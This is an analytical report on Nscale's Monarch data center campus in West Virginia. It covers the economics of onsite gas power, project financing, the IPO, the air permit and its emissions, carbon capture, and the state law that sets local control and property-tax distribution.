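Electricity from Monarch's engines should cost about $65 per MWh, or $81 for each MWh the computers use once cooling and losses are included. Anthropic is paying about $16 billion a year per gigawatt, so power is only about 4% of what it pays. Thomas's revenue estimate implied a larger share because it was lower per gigawatt. The newer chips do more computing with each megawatt, which probably explains much of why Anthropic is paying more.

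Anthropic's building would use about 5 million MWh of electricity a year. If the price doubled to $130 per MWh, its power bill would rise by $327 million a year. That is $27 million a month, compared with the $625 million a month the contract brings in.

Revenue overstates the cost of a delay, however, since a contract that starts late may still run for its full six years. A better measure is what Nscale would lose on a finished building with no electricity. Developing the three buildings and the power plant will cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to planning documents cited by The Next Web. One building's share, a third of the total, is about $24 billion, of which nearly $16 billion is for chips. At 10% a year, financing that share would cost about $200 million a month. The chips would also lose about $218 million in value each month if they depreciate evenly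 over six years.

Each month of waiting would therefore cost Nscale about $420 million, as much as it would pay in extra electricity costs over 15 months if the price doubled. If onsite engines save two years of waiting compared with a grid connection, they are clearly the better choice, even if their power is expensive.

Customers are also in a hurry, because a company that is short of chips loses sales while it waits for more. Data Centre Review reports that demand for Claude grew so fast earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had to tighten usage limits. Anthropic planned to relax them after renting more than 300 MW of computing capacity from SpaceX.

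But early power is of little value to Nscale until Anthropic's building also has chips, cooling and a permit. Anthropic's chips are due to start running in late 2027. The electricity that AIP and Caterpillar promised in January to deliver in 2026 would have been useful for construction and for testing the engines, but it would have earned almost nothing.

The calculation also assumes that a developer would buy the chips before it was sure of the electricity. If Nscale expected a delay and postponed its chip order, it would avoid much of the $420 million a month, though it might lose its place in NVIDIA's queue. Onsite power would then save less, but probably still far more than the extra cost of the electricity.

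### How will Nscale pay for the campus?

Nscale has disclosed that it has no committed financing for the Anthropic agreements, according to Rijo. The lack of financing is probably the largest commercial risk to Monarch. Anthropic has promised to pay for computing, but Nscale first has to raise the money to build the data center.

Nscale had $3.6 billion in cash and $5.5 billion in debt on September 30. The $1 billion that NVIDIA was due to invest in November and the $3 billion that Nscale may raise from its share sale would bring its cash to about $7.6 billion. That is less than a third of the $24 billion for Anthropic's building at Monarch, and Nscale has other sites to build too.

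Most of the money will therefore have to come from lenders. Nscale may borrow as it did for data centers in Texas and North Carolina, for which it announced about $3 billion of delayed draw term loans on August 31 (Nscale, 2026). With these loans, the lender commits to a total and the borrower takes the money in stages as it buys equipment. Both loans received investment-grade ratings, which means the rating agency considered default fairly unlikely.

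Lenders to a young company with large losses rely mostly on the customer's contract. Nscale's contracts are usually take-or-pay, so the customer pays for its capacity, used or not. That makes income predictable once the data center is running, but a customer doesn't normally start paying until the capacity is ready. The lenders would therefore bear much of the risk of a late permit, a late pipeline or a failed engine test.

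Borrowing for Monarch will be harder than it was for the two smaller sites. Anthropic's building alone would cost about eight times the two loans combined. Microsoft has one of the strongest credit ratings of any company. Nscale's projects for Microsoft include a Texas site, so Microsoft's credit may well have helped with the larger loan. Lenders would probably have offered better terms for Monarch if Microsoft had stayed.

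The power plant should be easier to finance than the chips. Its earlier estimated cost of $3.2 billion is less than 5% of the $71 billion, and Caterpillar Financial had already offered to help AIP pay for the engines. A lender could resell engines more easily than a half-finished data center in Mason County. Engines also last for decades, while chips can lose most of their value within a few years.

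The Anthropic contract looks profitable enough to support a lot of debt. It would bring in up to $44.6 billion over six years from a building that costs about $24 billion, though Nscale also has to pay interest, wages, maintenance and fuel. Its backers can reasonably argue that lenders will compete to finance such a contract. The weak point is that Nscale has to order chips and build before it has any income from the site.

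### The planned share sale

Nscale filed publicly on September 18 to sell shares on the New York Stock Exchange. When it amended the filing on November 12, it still gave no price range or number of shares, so investors had not yet set a value on the company.

A week after the first filing, Nscale arranged $3.36 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares when the company lists. The total includes NVIDIA's $1 billion. The hedge fund Third Point led the investors, who also included Apollo, Citadel and 8090 Industries. The noteholders will get their shares for less than the public pays. Nscale was reportedly seeking a valuation of up to $35 billion, more than twice its valuation earlier in the year.

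That valuation depends heavily on Monarch. *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale was promoting $51 billion of contracts in early August. Four weeks later the total had doubled to $103.4 billion. Anthropic accounted for most of the increase, and its agreements are now about 43% of the total. Only $2.6 billion of the contracts was active at the end of August.

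TechFeed reports that Nscale has also shown investors an illustrative scenario in which its contracts produce $18.1 billion of revenue a year. The company earned $33 million in 2025. Anthropic's payments would make up roughly two fifths of the $18.1 billion, so a long delay at Monarch would hurt the whole company, and a failed share sale would make Monarch harder to finish. The Information's *How Nscale's Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* is skeptical for much the same reason. The skepticism seems fair because, although a signed contract is much better than a letter of intent, investors would be paying mostly for data centers that Nscale has yet to finance and build.

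### Does Loughton matter for Monarch?

In October, Microsoft canceled an agreement to rent computing at Nscale's planned data center in Loughton, England. Grid officials had told Nscale that they couldn't supply enough power until the 2030s, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). Nscale had planned to install 23,040 chips there by early 2027, with an initial capacity of 50 MW.

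Wheatley calls the cancellation a "massive setback" for the share sale. By size alone, that seems too strong, because 50 MW is less than 4% of Nscale's active and contracted capacity. Nscale said its other contracts with Microsoft were unaffected. Microsoft had reportedly already left Monarch, so the cancellation could not have caused its departure.

Loughton was cancelled because it depended on a grid connection that would have come years too late, which supports the decision to generate Monarch's power onsite. Nscale is now looking for other ways to power the Loughton site.

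Loughton is more worrying as evidence of how customers react to delays. Microsoft had an agreement there and still left when Nscale couldn't deliver. Anthropic may have a similar right to leave if Monarch is late, although the companies haven't published those terms. Monarch avoids the wait for the grid, but it depends on a new gas pipeline and an air permit. Nscale has also had construction problems that an onsite power plant wouldn't prevent. Wheatley reports leaks in the cooling system, regulatory problems and a fire at one of Nscale's Norwegian sites.

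## What will the plant emit, and does it have an air permit?

In early December 2026, Monarch's power plant still had no final air permit. Nscale's subsidiary Monarch Cloud Campus LLC applied for one on April 20, and WVDEP, the state's environmental regulator, has since preliminarily found that the plant can meet the rules. Meadows reported on December 1 that, according to WVDEP's review, the 864 engines could emit about 619 short tons of hazardous air pollutants a year, including about 299 of formaldehyde. If the engines ran nonstop at full output, they would release about 8.5 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year.

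A short ton is 2,000 pounds, or about 0.91 metric tons. US air permits use short tons, while climate figures usually use metric tons.

### What comes out of a gas engine?

If natural gas burned perfectly, the exhaust would contain only carbon dioxide, water vapor and leftover air. In a real engine, some of the fuel doesn't burn completely, and the flame's heat makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air react. The reductions below are typical engineering values, not figures from Monarch's application.

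| Pollutant | Why the engine emits it | Main control | Typical reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | Nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine in the hot flame | SCR | 90% or more |
| Carbon monoxide | Fuel burns only partway | Oxidation catalyst | 90% or more |
| Formaldehyde | Fuel burns only partway, mostly near cool metal | Oxidation catalyst | 80–95% |
| Methane | Some gas never burns | Engine design | Catalysts remove little |
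| Fine particles | Lubricating oil, and vapors that condense as the exhaust cools | Maintenance | Catalysts remove little |
| Carbon dioxide | Carbon in the fuel burns fully | Carbon capture | None without a capture plant |

Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. SCR removes them with ammonia. A pump sprays urea solution into the hot exhaust, the urea breaks down into ammonia, and the ammonia reacts with the nitrogen oxides on the surface of a catalyst:

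4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O.

Even with good controls, this many engines would be a large source of air pollution. Together they produce about 3.04 million horsepower. Lean-burn engines commonly emit around 0.5 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour before treatment, or about 14,700 short tons a year if all of them ran nonstop at full output. Removing 90% would leave about 1,470 short tons a year and use roughly 55 metric tons of urea solution a day, or two or three tanker loads.

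Too little urea leaves nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, and too much lets ammonia escape, which can form fine particles. The right dose changes with the engine's load, so the batteries that smooth Monarch's load swings should also make the exhaust easier to clean.

An oxidation catalyst needs no added chemical. The exhaust passes through a honeycomb coated with metals such as platinum, where carbon monoxide and formaldehyde react with leftover oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. The catalyst works only when hot, so an engine pollutes more in the first minutes after a cold start.

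Fine particles get deep into the lungs and can trigger heart and asthma attacks. The Environmental Protection Network's *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers* (2026) cites an estimate that air pollution linked to data centers could cause $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion a year in US public health costs by 2028, and roughly 1,300 premature deaths if the industry grows quickly. That national estimate includes pollution from power plants on the grid. We can't work out Monarch's share from its size alone, because the harm also depends on how many people live downwind.

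### Why is formaldehyde the main concern?

Methane forms formaldehyde as an intermediate product when it burns. The flame first strips hydrogen from the methane, the remaining fragment reacts with oxygen to form formaldehyde, and the formaldehyde then burns to carbon monoxide and finally carbon dioxide. In the hot middle of the cylinder, this takes a tiny fraction of a second. But the flame goes out near the cooler cylinder walls and in the narrow gap around the piston. Gas from those places mixes back in as the piston descends, when the temperature is high enough to start the reaction but too low to finish it.

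In lean-burn engines, the extra air that keeps nitrogen oxides low also leaves more fuel partly burned. An engine that misfires emits even more of this fuel.

Formaldehyde irritates the eyes, nose and throat and can make asthma worse. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies it as a human carcinogen, with evidence that it causes leukemia and cancer of the upper throat. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that breathing one extra microgram per cubic meter of air for a lifetime raises a person's cancer risk by about 1 in 100,000.

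How much formaldehyde Monarch's neighbors breathe will depend not only on the yearly tonnage but also on the wind, the height of the exhaust stacks and their distance from the plant. If the plant raised the average concentration at a nearby home by half a microgram per cubic meter, for example, the EPA's estimate would imply an added lifetime cancer risk of about 5 in a million. Sunlight breaks formaldehyde down within hours, so exposure would be highest close to the site. According to Ross, there is a subdivision next to it.

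#### How well must the catalysts work?

The 299-ton figure seems to assume very good control. The EPA's standard emission factor for this kind of engine is 0.0528 pounds of formaldehyde per million Btu of fuel. At full output all year, Monarch's engines would burn about 161 million million-Btu, which gives

161 million × 0.0528 pounds ≈ 8.5 million pounds, or about 4,250 short tons.

The catalysts would have to destroy about 93% of the formaldehyde to cut emissions from 4,250 to 299 short tons. AIP and Caterpillar listed SCR in January, but SCR alone would not remove that much, so the plant almost certainly needs oxidation catalysts too. If the catalysts removed only 85%, the plant would emit about 640 short tons, more than twice the preliminary figure. Catalysts become less effective as compounds from the lubricating oil coat them, so an operator has to clean or replace them.

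Federal rules for engines would allow considerably more formaldehyde. A new lean-burn engine at a major source of hazardous pollutants must either cut its carbon monoxide by 93%, which regulators treat as a stand-in for formaldehyde, or keep formaldehyde below 14 parts per million in the exhaust. At 14 parts per million, Monarch could emit about 2,700 short tons a year. To hold the plant to 299 tons, WVDEP would need to write a tighter limit into the permit and require tests that can show whether the engines meet it.

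The federal rule normally requires the operator to test each engine's emissions twice a year at first, which comes to 1,728 tests a year for the whole plant, or almost five a day. An operator that passes can later test annually. Between tests, it has to monitor the temperature of each catalyst and the pressure drop across it, since a change in either can reveal a fault.

Turbines would emit much less formaldehyde because they burn fuel continuously and less of it touches cool metal. By the EPA's standard emission factors, a gas turbine without a catalyst emits about a fifth as much formaldehyde per unit of fuel as Monarch's engines would with catalysts. This is probably the strongest environmental argument against AIP's choice of engines over turbines.

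### What does major-source status require?

Federal law uses the term "major source" in more than one program, each with its own threshold.

| Program | Threshold, short tons a year | Monarch |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous air pollutants, any single one | 10 | About 299 of formaldehyde |
| Hazardous air pollutants, all together | 25 | About 619 |
| Prevention of significant deterioration, for an engine plant | 250 of a common pollutant such as nitrogen oxides | About 1,470 of nitrogen oxides, by the estimate above |

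The roughly 320 short tons of hazardous pollutants other than formaldehyde are probably mostly acetaldehyde, acrolein and methanol, which engines produce in much the same way as formaldehyde.

The Prevention of Significant Deterioration program protects air quality in places that already meet national standards. West Virginia's version, the state Department of Environmental Protection's rule *45CSR14*, requires a developer to get a permit before building a major source of air pollution. The applicant has to use the best available control technology, which regulators choose case by case after weighing cost, and run computer models of how the pollution will spread. The models have to include other large sources around Monarch, such as the Mountaineer coal plant in the same county and the Gavin and Kyger Creek coal plants across the Ohio River.

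Monarch almost certainly falls under this program, because its engines would have to remove more than 98% of their nitrogen oxides to stay below 250 short tons. Smaller projects can stay below that threshold. TransGas, another developer, proposed two off-grid power plants for data centers in Mingo County. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (WVDEP) listed potential emissions of 194.30 short tons of nitrogen oxides in its public notice. WVDEP handled the Wharncliffe plant as a minor source, which involves less review.

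In September, the EPA rolled back limits on power plant emissions, according to News and Sentinel's *Praise, concerns pour in for repeal of power plant emissions rules* (2026). The change will probably have little effect on Monarch's permit, because federal power plant standards mainly cover boilers and large turbines, and piston engines have separate rules.

### Where is the application?

The table follows the steps that Morgan King described to Ross in May. King is with the West Virginia Citizen Action Group, which has raised concerns about the plant.

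| Step | What happens | Monarch, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer lists its equipment and emissions | Filed April 20 |
| Completeness check | WVDEP accepts the application or asks for more information | Apparently passed |
| Preliminary review and draft permit | WVDEP has 90 days to decide whether to issue a draft permit | Review finds that the plant can meet the rules |
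| Public comment | 30 days, sometimes with a public meeting | No closing date on WVDEP's list |
| Final decision | WVDEP issues or refuses the permit | Pending |

The 90 days start only when the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (WVDEP) considers the application complete. TransGas applied for its Wharncliffe plant on March 26, 2025, and submitted a revised application before WVDEP deemed it complete on June 4, according to the agency's engineering evaluation. That made the deadline September 2, but WVDEP signed *Construction Permit R13-3715* (2025) on October 2, a little over six months after TransGas applied. Monarch has already taken longer, which is unsurprising for a much larger plant.

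The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (WVDEP) still lists Monarch as open on its *NSR Permit Applications* page, with no permit number or comment deadline. (NSR is New Source Review, the federal program for permits to build new sources of air pollution.) WVDEP accepts comments on any open application without a closing date, so residents can comment before the formal notice. When it holds a public meeting, it considers spoken comments made there and written comments sent by the deadline.

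An earlier major-source permit gives some idea of how long the last steps take. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection published its preliminary decision on Mountain State Clean Energy's gas plant on October 1, 2021. Its *Final Determination for R14-0038* (2022) followed on January 5, 2022, about 14 weeks later. At the same pace, a Monarch comment period that opened in mid-December 2026 would lead to a decision in late March 2027.

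#### Is WVDEP likely to refuse?

WVDEP will probably approve the plant, perhaps with changes to the limits or the testing. It also found preliminarily that TransGas's plants would meet all state and federal requirements, and it later issued the Wharncliffe permit. In Tucker County, WVDEP approved Fundamental Data's power plant even though most of the public comments opposed it, according to Government Technology's *Acknowledging Opposition, West Virginia OKs Data Center*. It did the same with Fidelis's biomass plant near Monarch, as Tony reported.

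WVDEP judges an air permit application against specific standards, so residents' opposition to the plant gives it no legal ground to refuse the permit. Residents have a better chance if they can show that the application underestimates emissions, leaves out a nearby source or assumes catalysts that work better than the manufacturer guarantees.

Opponents can appeal a final permit. In late August 2026, conservation groups' challenges to the Tucker County permit, and to WVDEP's decision to let the developer hide parts of its application, were dismissed on procedural grounds, according to *Community, Conservation Groups Ask Courts To Properly Review Challenges To Data Center* (Schulz, 2026).

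After approval, Monarch will probably also have to apply for an operating permit within 12 months of starting up, as TransGas must. An operating permit combines all of a plant's air requirements in one document, and the owner must certify each year that the plant complies.

### What may Nscale build before approval?

Nscale can prepare the site and probably put up some buildings, but it can't install the engines. Federal rules have long barred developers from starting permanent construction of a major source of air pollution without a permit. Regulators traditionally allowed clearing and grading, but not foundations or underground pipes for the polluting equipment.

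In September 2025, the EPA said it would interpret the rule more loosely and let developers build the parts of a site that emit nothing. Under that interpretation, Nscale could build data halls while WVDEP reviews the engines. At Monarch, the data halls and engines may be hard to separate, because each group of 72 generators serves one wing of a building.

Work had started by July, when the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection ordered Monarch Cloud Campus to fix stormwater violations (*WVDEP Issues Enforcement Order Following Stormwater Violations at Monarch Cloud Campus*, 2026). In September, Jenkins reported that building construction would start soon and that the project was still hiring. Neither report shows that Nscale had begun installing engines.

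By building early, Nscale risks WVDEP requiring different equipment or a different layout. The Environmental Protection Network worries about the risk to the public. It counts at least 30 federal actions since January 2025 that could increase health risks from pollution, weaken safeguards or shift costs to communities, including some that let projects go ahead with less public input. Its general point is fair, since a regulator may find it harder to refuse a power plant once the buildings that need it are standing.

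### How much carbon dioxide will the plant emit?

Pipeline gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each million Btu burned. At the heat rate used to estimate Monarch's power costs, 8.5 million Btu per MWh, constant full output gives

2,160 MW × 8,760 hours × 8.5 × 53 kg ≈ 8.5 million metric tons a year.

This is about 450 kilograms per MWh, roughly half as much as a typical coal plant emits and about a quarter more than an efficient combined-cycle gas plant. At the estimated load of 1,725 MW, the first phase would emit about 6.8 million metric tons a year. An 8 GW campus at full output would emit about 32 million.

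A coal plant the size of Mountaineer, AEP's 1,300 MW plant in Mason County, would emit very roughly 6.5 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year if it ran at 60% of its capacity. Monarch's first phase would emit about as much while producing more than twice as much electricity.

Unburned methane would add to the plant's warming effect. If 2% of the gas passed through the engines unburned, which is plausible for lean-burn engines, Monarch would emit about 60,000 metric tons of methane a year at full output. Over a century, that would cause about as much warming as 1.7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, raising the plant's climate impact by a fifth. Leaks from wells and pipelines would add more warming.

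Monarch's carbon emissions would be fairly typical for an onsite plant of its size. The 74 gas plants in the Environmental Integrity Project survey could emit 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year from 143 GW, or about 4.6 million tons per gigawatt. Monarch would emit about 9.4 million short tons of carbon dioxide a year, or 4.4 million per gigawatt. Its total is about 1.4% of the survey's.

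Monarch compares less well on nitrogen oxides. If its SCR removed 90% of them, it would emit about 680 tons a year per gigawatt, more than twice the survey average of about 310. It would need to remove about 95% to match that average. Together, the surveyed plants could emit 44,281 tons of nitrogen oxides and 32,684 tons of fine particles a year, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *74 gas power plants proposed for U.S. data centers*.

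The survey recommends that data centers use solar and wind power with batteries or, failing that, efficient plants such as combined-cycle turbines. A combined-cycle plant would have cut Monarch's carbon dioxide and formaldehyde emissions, but AIP would have had to wait much longer for the turbines.

### The Sierra Club's ranking and the state's reply

On November 17, the environmental group Sierra Club named Monarch among the 12 onsite gas plants for data centers with the highest potential carbon dioxide emissions. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence, Real Pollution*, is based on a modified version of the Environmental Integrity Project's September data, with emissions for the top 12 taken from permit applications. Together these 12 projects have more than 45 GW of planned gas generation and could emit nearly 180 million short tons of carbon dioxide a year. The Sierra Club says this equals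 the emissions of the electricity sectors of Florida and Pennsylvania.

A project's place in the ranking depends mostly on its size. The 12 projects average about 4 million short tons per gigawatt, close to Monarch's 4.4 million. They average about 15 million short tons each, so Monarch's first phase, at about 9.4 million, is probably in the lower part of the group. The Sierra Club notes that Monarch's application covers only 2.1 GW of a planned 8 GW. With all 8 GW, Monarch would emit about 35 million short tons, well above the group's average.

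Monarch has only applied for a permit, so the Sierra Club is wrong to describe all 12 projects as "permitted to emit" this much. The group's national forecast is less convincing than its ranking because it adds another 331 million tons a year by 2030 from all the other onsite gas projects, many of which developers will probably cancel or delay. Thomas expects no more than 13 GW of onsite power to be running by the end of 2027.

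Other counts differ mainly in which projects they include. Taft (2026) reported in *Gas-Fired Data Centers Could Emit More Greenhouse Gases Than Entire Nations* that a group of projects linked to Microsoft, xAI and other technology companies could emit more than 129 million tons a year.

#### Does Monarch pollute no more than existing power plants?

Nick Preservati, director of the West Virginia Office of Energy, replied to the Sierra Club in a West Virginia Watch article on November 27. He said the maximum emissions were in line with, and "in some cases below", what existing power plants already emit. He also said the Sierra Club had acknowledged limitations in its study.

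Preservati is right about carbon dioxide. The first phase's emissions would be in the same range as those of the state's large coal plants, but it would emit far less sulfur dioxide and mercury.

The answer for toxic pollutants depends on which ones are counted. PlainEnviro's *West Virginia Environmental Profile* lists the total toxic releases that large plants have reported to the EPA. Monarch's potential 619 short tons (1.24 million pounds) would put it in the middle of the state's power stations.

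| Plant | Toxic pollutants, pounds |
|---|---|
| Harrison Power Station | 3.6 million reported |
| Amos | 3.1 million reported |
| Pleasants Power Station | 1.4 million reported |
| Monarch, first phase | 1.24 million potential, air only |
| Fort Martin Power Station | 1.1 million reported |
| Mountaineer | 0.68 million reported |

This comparison makes Monarch look cleaner than it should, because the coal plants' totals can include waste sent to landfills or released into water as well as air pollution. The EPA also uses a different list of chemicals for those reports.

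Preservati's comparison with coal plants doesn't hold for formaldehyde. By the EPA's standard emission factor, a power plant that burned 3.5 million tons of coal a year would emit less than half a short ton of formaldehyde. Monarch's potential emissions are hundreds of times higher.

#### Potential and actual emissions

Meadows argues that the Sierra Club should have waited for data from the running plant instead of ranking it by its potential to emit, which is the most it could emit under its design and permit limits. Actual emissions are usually lower, but a regulator has to decide before the plant exists, so it can only use potential emissions. The Texas Tribune reports that nine plants planned in Texas would emit more greenhouse gases than most countries even at half their permitted levels.

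Jonathan Koomey, who has studied data centers' energy use for decades, argues that power plants that serve data centers may run closer to their permitted maximum than plants on the grid. Grid operators turn many gas plants down at night or when cheaper power is available. A data center full of expensive chips runs day and night, and one that isn't connected to the grid can't buy cheaper power elsewhere.

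Monarch's figures support Koomey's point if Nscale fills the campus. The table is based on the assumption that formaldehyde emissions fall in proportion to output, though engines at low load can emit more per unit of fuel.

| Average output | Share of maximum | Carbon dioxide, metric tons a year | Formaldehyde, short tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,160 MW, every engine at full output | 100% | 8.5 million | 299 |
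| 1,725 MW, all three buildings full | 80% | 6.8 million | About 240 |
| 575 MW, Anthropic's building only | 27% | 2.3 million | About 80 |

Because some engines are spares, a fully occupied campus would run the plant at about 80% of its maximum, compared with an average of 60% or less for many gas plants on the grid. The number of customers affects emissions much more than this difference does. With only Anthropic's building running, Monarch would emit about a quarter of its potential emissions.

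Actual emissions could also exceed the estimates if the catalysts perform worse than assumed in the application. Meadows, who supports the project, wants the state to explain how it will verify compliance and enforce the limits, a request both sides should be able to support. Publishing the test results for each engine would settle much of the dispute within a year of start-up.

### Could Nscale bury the carbon dioxide?

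The carbon storage plan comes from Fidelis's earlier hydrogen project. Pete Hollis, president of its affiliate Fidelis-Capio Sequestration, also presented the Mason County campus to state legislators as a local power grid that could attract large data centers, according to 1619 Education. Nscale has not published a date, cost or capacity for capturing carbon dioxide from the gas engines.

AEP showed at its Mountaineer plant that carbon dioxide storage can work in Mason County. From 2009 to 2011, it captured carbon dioxide from a small part of the plant's exhaust and injected about 37,000 metric tons into rock deep underground, though Monarch's first phase at full output would produce that much in less than two days. AEP then dropped a larger version, partly because it couldn't be sure of recovering the cost from its customers.

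Capturing carbon dioxide would be much harder with engines than with the hydrogen plant that Fidelis first proposed. Making hydrogen from gas produces a fairly concentrated stream of carbon dioxide. A lean-burn engine's exhaust contains only about 5%, compared with 12% to 14% at a coal plant, because the engine takes in so much extra air. Nscale would also have to collect exhaust from 864 engines spread over 12 power nodes.

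Capturing 90% of the plant's CO2 at full output would mean capturing about 7.7 million metric tons a year. With common solvents, this would take very roughly 850 MW of heat. The engines' hot exhaust could plausibly supply most of that heat, which is an advantage of the site. Compressing the captured CO2 for the pipeline would also take about 100 MW of electricity, the output of about 40 engines.

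A federal tax credit pays up to $85 for each metric ton stored, or about $650 million a year for 7.7 million tons. That is more than Monarch's estimated fuel bill of about $480 million at full output and $3 gas. But capture from such dilute exhaust often costs more than $100 per ton, so the credit alone might not cover the cost. The storage wells would also need their own permits and many years of monitoring.

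Fidelis's 2023 target of storing about 10 million metric tons a year would have been enough for Monarch's first phase but less than a third of what the full 8 GW would need.

The biomass plant would capture about 0.84 million metric tons a year, only a tenth of the first phase's emissions at full output. MGS CNP 1 plans to sell the credits, so Nscale could count them against Monarch's emissions only if it bought them.

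## What do state law and the project mean for Mason County?

West Virginia's House Bill 2014 prevents Mason County from applying its own zoning, noise or building rules to Monarch. It also sends about 40% of the new property tax out of the county and leaves the county the rest. The state treasurer estimates that Monarch and a second campus, Tamarack, could bring the county's schools about $90 million a year. That money depends on finishing the first buildings, not the full 8 GW. The project has already caused harm, including flooded homes next to the construction site.

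### Monarch's two state certifications

West Virginia businesses generally have to buy electricity from a regulated utility. A 2022 law made an exception for a few large industrial sites, and in December of that year the state designated Fidelis's land as one of them. In 2023 the Governor's Office described the site as one of two in the state. Expansion Solutions, a trade magazine, identifies the provision as section 5B-2-21 of the state code.

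HB 2014, the Power Generation and Consumption Act, renamed these places "microgrid districts", according to Hogan Lovells' *West Virginia expands microgrid access for high impact data centers*. Monarch therefore had its microgrid status more than two years before the law. Governor Patrick Morrisey signed the bill in Point Pleasant in April 2025, and the West Virginia Governor's Office's *Governor Patrick Morrisey signs Power Generation and Consumption* describes Monarch as a project the law "is designed to attract". The law took effect on July 11, 2025, according to The Intelligencer's *Site certification rules released for West Virginia's new data center microgrid law* (2025).

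HB 2014 also created a separate certification for high-impact data centers. On September 3, 2026, Morrisey announced that the state had certified two in Mason County, Monarch and Tamarack (Schulz (2026), in *Second Certified Data Center Announced For Mason County*).

| | Microgrid district | High-impact data center |
|---|---|---|
| Section of the state code | 5B-2-21 | 5B-2-21a |
| Monarch's status | Designated in December 2022 | Certification announced September 3, 2026 |
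| Main requirements | At most 2,250 acres, and needed to attract at least two businesses | At least 90 MW for computers and their supporting equipment, in service on or after July 1, 2025 |
| Main effect | The owner can generate and sell power on the site without state approval of its rates | A special division of the property tax |
| County zoning and noise rules | Do not apply | Do not apply |

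The 2,250-acre limit comes from the West Virginia Legislature's *Certified Microgrid Development Program*. AIP and Nscale gave exactly that area for Monarch, which may be why they didn't use the 2,380-acre figure that appears elsewhere.

A district can send no more than 10% of its electricity outside, and only to the wholesale market. If Monarch's own load were 1,725 MW, it could export about 190 MW on average. The cap would limit its profits from any later grid connection.

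HB 2014 added requirements for new districts but exempted those certified by January 1, 2024. A new applicant has to give the state a confidential letter with its costs, milestones and evidence that it can pay for the project. Monarch is exempt from that requirement, although Nscale still has no committed financing for the Anthropic contract.

The data center certification is close to automatic. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Data Centers*, the commerce secretary must certify any project that meets the definition and has 14 days to confirm that it does. Monarch's planned 1.38 GW is about 15 times the minimum. The section contains no environmental test and lets companies withhold business information from public records requests. However, Adams reported that rules the legislature approved in early 2026 require applicants to describe significant effects on nearby homes, schools and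 historic sites, including water use and environmental risks, and to submit a plan to offset them.

Monarch probably became exempt from local rules as soon as HB 2014 took effect, because it was already a certified district. The 2026 certification mainly affects Monarch's taxes.

#### Tamarack

Starwood Digital Ventures, part of a Florida real estate group, plans to spend $12 billion on Tamarack, about 20 miles north of Monarch. Its 2.16 GW of grid power happens to equal the installed capacity of Monarch's first phase. Coyne (2026), in *New data center project coming to Mason County, W.Va*, reports that Starwood plans a closed-loop cooling system, which reuses its water. Starwood's chief executive, Anthony Balestieri, said HB 2014 attracted the company to the state.

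### Which local rules still apply?

The West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects* bars counties and towns from limiting a certified project in any way. They can't enforce rules on zoning, land use, noise, lighting or views. They also can't require licenses or building permits, or inspect the work.

Monarch still has to follow the State Building Code, but the section doesn't name anyone to replace the county's inspectors. State and federal environmental law still applies, so the campus needs air and stormwater permits.

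The county can still collect money from certified projects, which pay the same property tax rates as other businesses, as well as local fees for services such as fire protection and ambulances. The projects must also cover the cost of supplying their water, sewer and other utility services.

One clause could protect Hope Gas's other customers. It bars charging customers outside a microgrid district for new utility property built "solely" to serve the district. But Hope has listed other possible users for its Mason County pipeline, so it could argue that the clause doesn't cover the pipeline.

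### Where will the property tax go?

West Virginia counties and school boards collect two main kinds of property tax. Elected officials set the regular levy, and voters approve excess levies to raise more money. Voters can also approve levies to repay bonds.

HB 2014 redirects only the regular levy on a data center's growth in value. The state measures that growth from the property's assessed value on July 1 of the year before certification. For Monarch, that date is July 1, 2025, before Nscale bought the project, so nearly everything Nscale builds will count as growth.

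The West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §11-6N* divides the regular levy on that growth as follows:

- 50% to a fund for reducing the state's personal income tax
- 30% to the host county
- 10% to all 55 counties, according to population
- 5% to economic development grants
- 5% to a fund for the electric grid

According to the West Virginia Department of Commerce's *County-by-County Tax Distribution*, 57.4% of a data center's property tax in Mason County goes through the special formula. The rest stays local, with 38.8% going to school excess and bond levies and 3.8% to the county's own levies. Doddridge County has the same three figures, which could be a copying error, but Mason's are close to those of neighboring Putnam and Jackson counties.

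The next table combines the formula with Mason County's percentages. The last column shows how much each recipient would get if the schools received $90 million.

| Recipient | Share of each $100 in new tax | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mason County schools | $38.80 | $90 million |
| Mason County government | $21.02 | $49 million |
| State income tax reduction | $28.70 | $67 million |
| All 55 counties | $5.74 | $13 million |
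| Economic development grants | $2.87 | $7 million |
| Electric grid fund | $2.87 | $7 million |

Mason County keeps about 60% of the total property tax. Coyne reports that the law diverts 70% of data center tax revenue to the state, and the Sierra Club's *Data Centers in the Mountain State* gives the same figure. That is correct for the regular levy, but the state's share of all the property tax is only 40%. In a county without excess levies, such as Tucker, the state's share would be 70%.

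#### How much does the county lose?

Under the ordinary rules, almost all of the regular levy would stay local. On average, school boards get 58.7% of it, county governments 40.5% and the state 0.8%, according to *Tax Impact of Data Centers on Local Communities*, a state Treasury analysis (Muchow, 2026). If those averages held in Mason County, its schools would get about $72 of each $100 instead of $39, and the county government would get $27 instead of $21.

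The schools' net loss is smaller than those figures. West Virginia's school funding formula cuts state aid to a county as its regular levy raises more, which would have offset much of the extra money, but excess levies don't reduce that aid.

HB 2014 also protects local revenue by banning payments in lieu of taxes for certified data centers. West Virginia counties have often used these deals to attract large employers, letting a company pay an agreed sum that is usually lower than its normal tax bill.

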